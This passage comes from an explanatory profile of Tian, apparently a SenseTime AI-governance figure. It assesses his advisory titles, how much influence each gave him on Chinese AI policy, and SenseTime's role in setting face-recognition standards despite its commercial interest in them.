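Chinese associations and think tanks often keep lists of outside experts they can ask for a talk, an article or comments on a draft. Being on such a list shows that an organisation finds someone useful, but it isn't a job and may involve little work. As with the visiting professorships, one title covers all five, so his roles may have differed.

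"Tencent News observer" most likely means a regular commentator. Tencent News's January 2026 interview is consistent with this but doesn't confirm the title. His roles on the science fiction and metaverse committees suggest that organisers also valued his ability to talk about the future to a general audience.

### Influence on policy

Most of these titles gave Tian an audience but no say in decisions, including the visiting professorships, the Tencent role and probably the APEC and UN invitations. The deputy deanship and the ministry project had more potential to influence decisions. The Internet Society of China and Xinhua think tank roles fall in between, since an industry association can help write voluntary codes and a state think tank can present ideas to officials.

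His job at SenseTime may have mattered more than any of these roles. In its November 2022 report, the company says it regularly passed its findings on AI governance to government departments. It also chaired or co-chaired several working groups on standards, and within half a year it helped with more than ten Chinese and international standards on AI ethics.

In his UN slides, Tian presents SenseTime's leadership of the national working group on face-recognition standards as a contribution to safe and sustainable cities. It makes sense to involve companies that build a technology in setting its standards, because they know a lot about how it fails. But SenseTime also sold face recognition, and strict standards could have cost it money. Tian was promoting this work to an international audience, whether or not he helped draft the standards.
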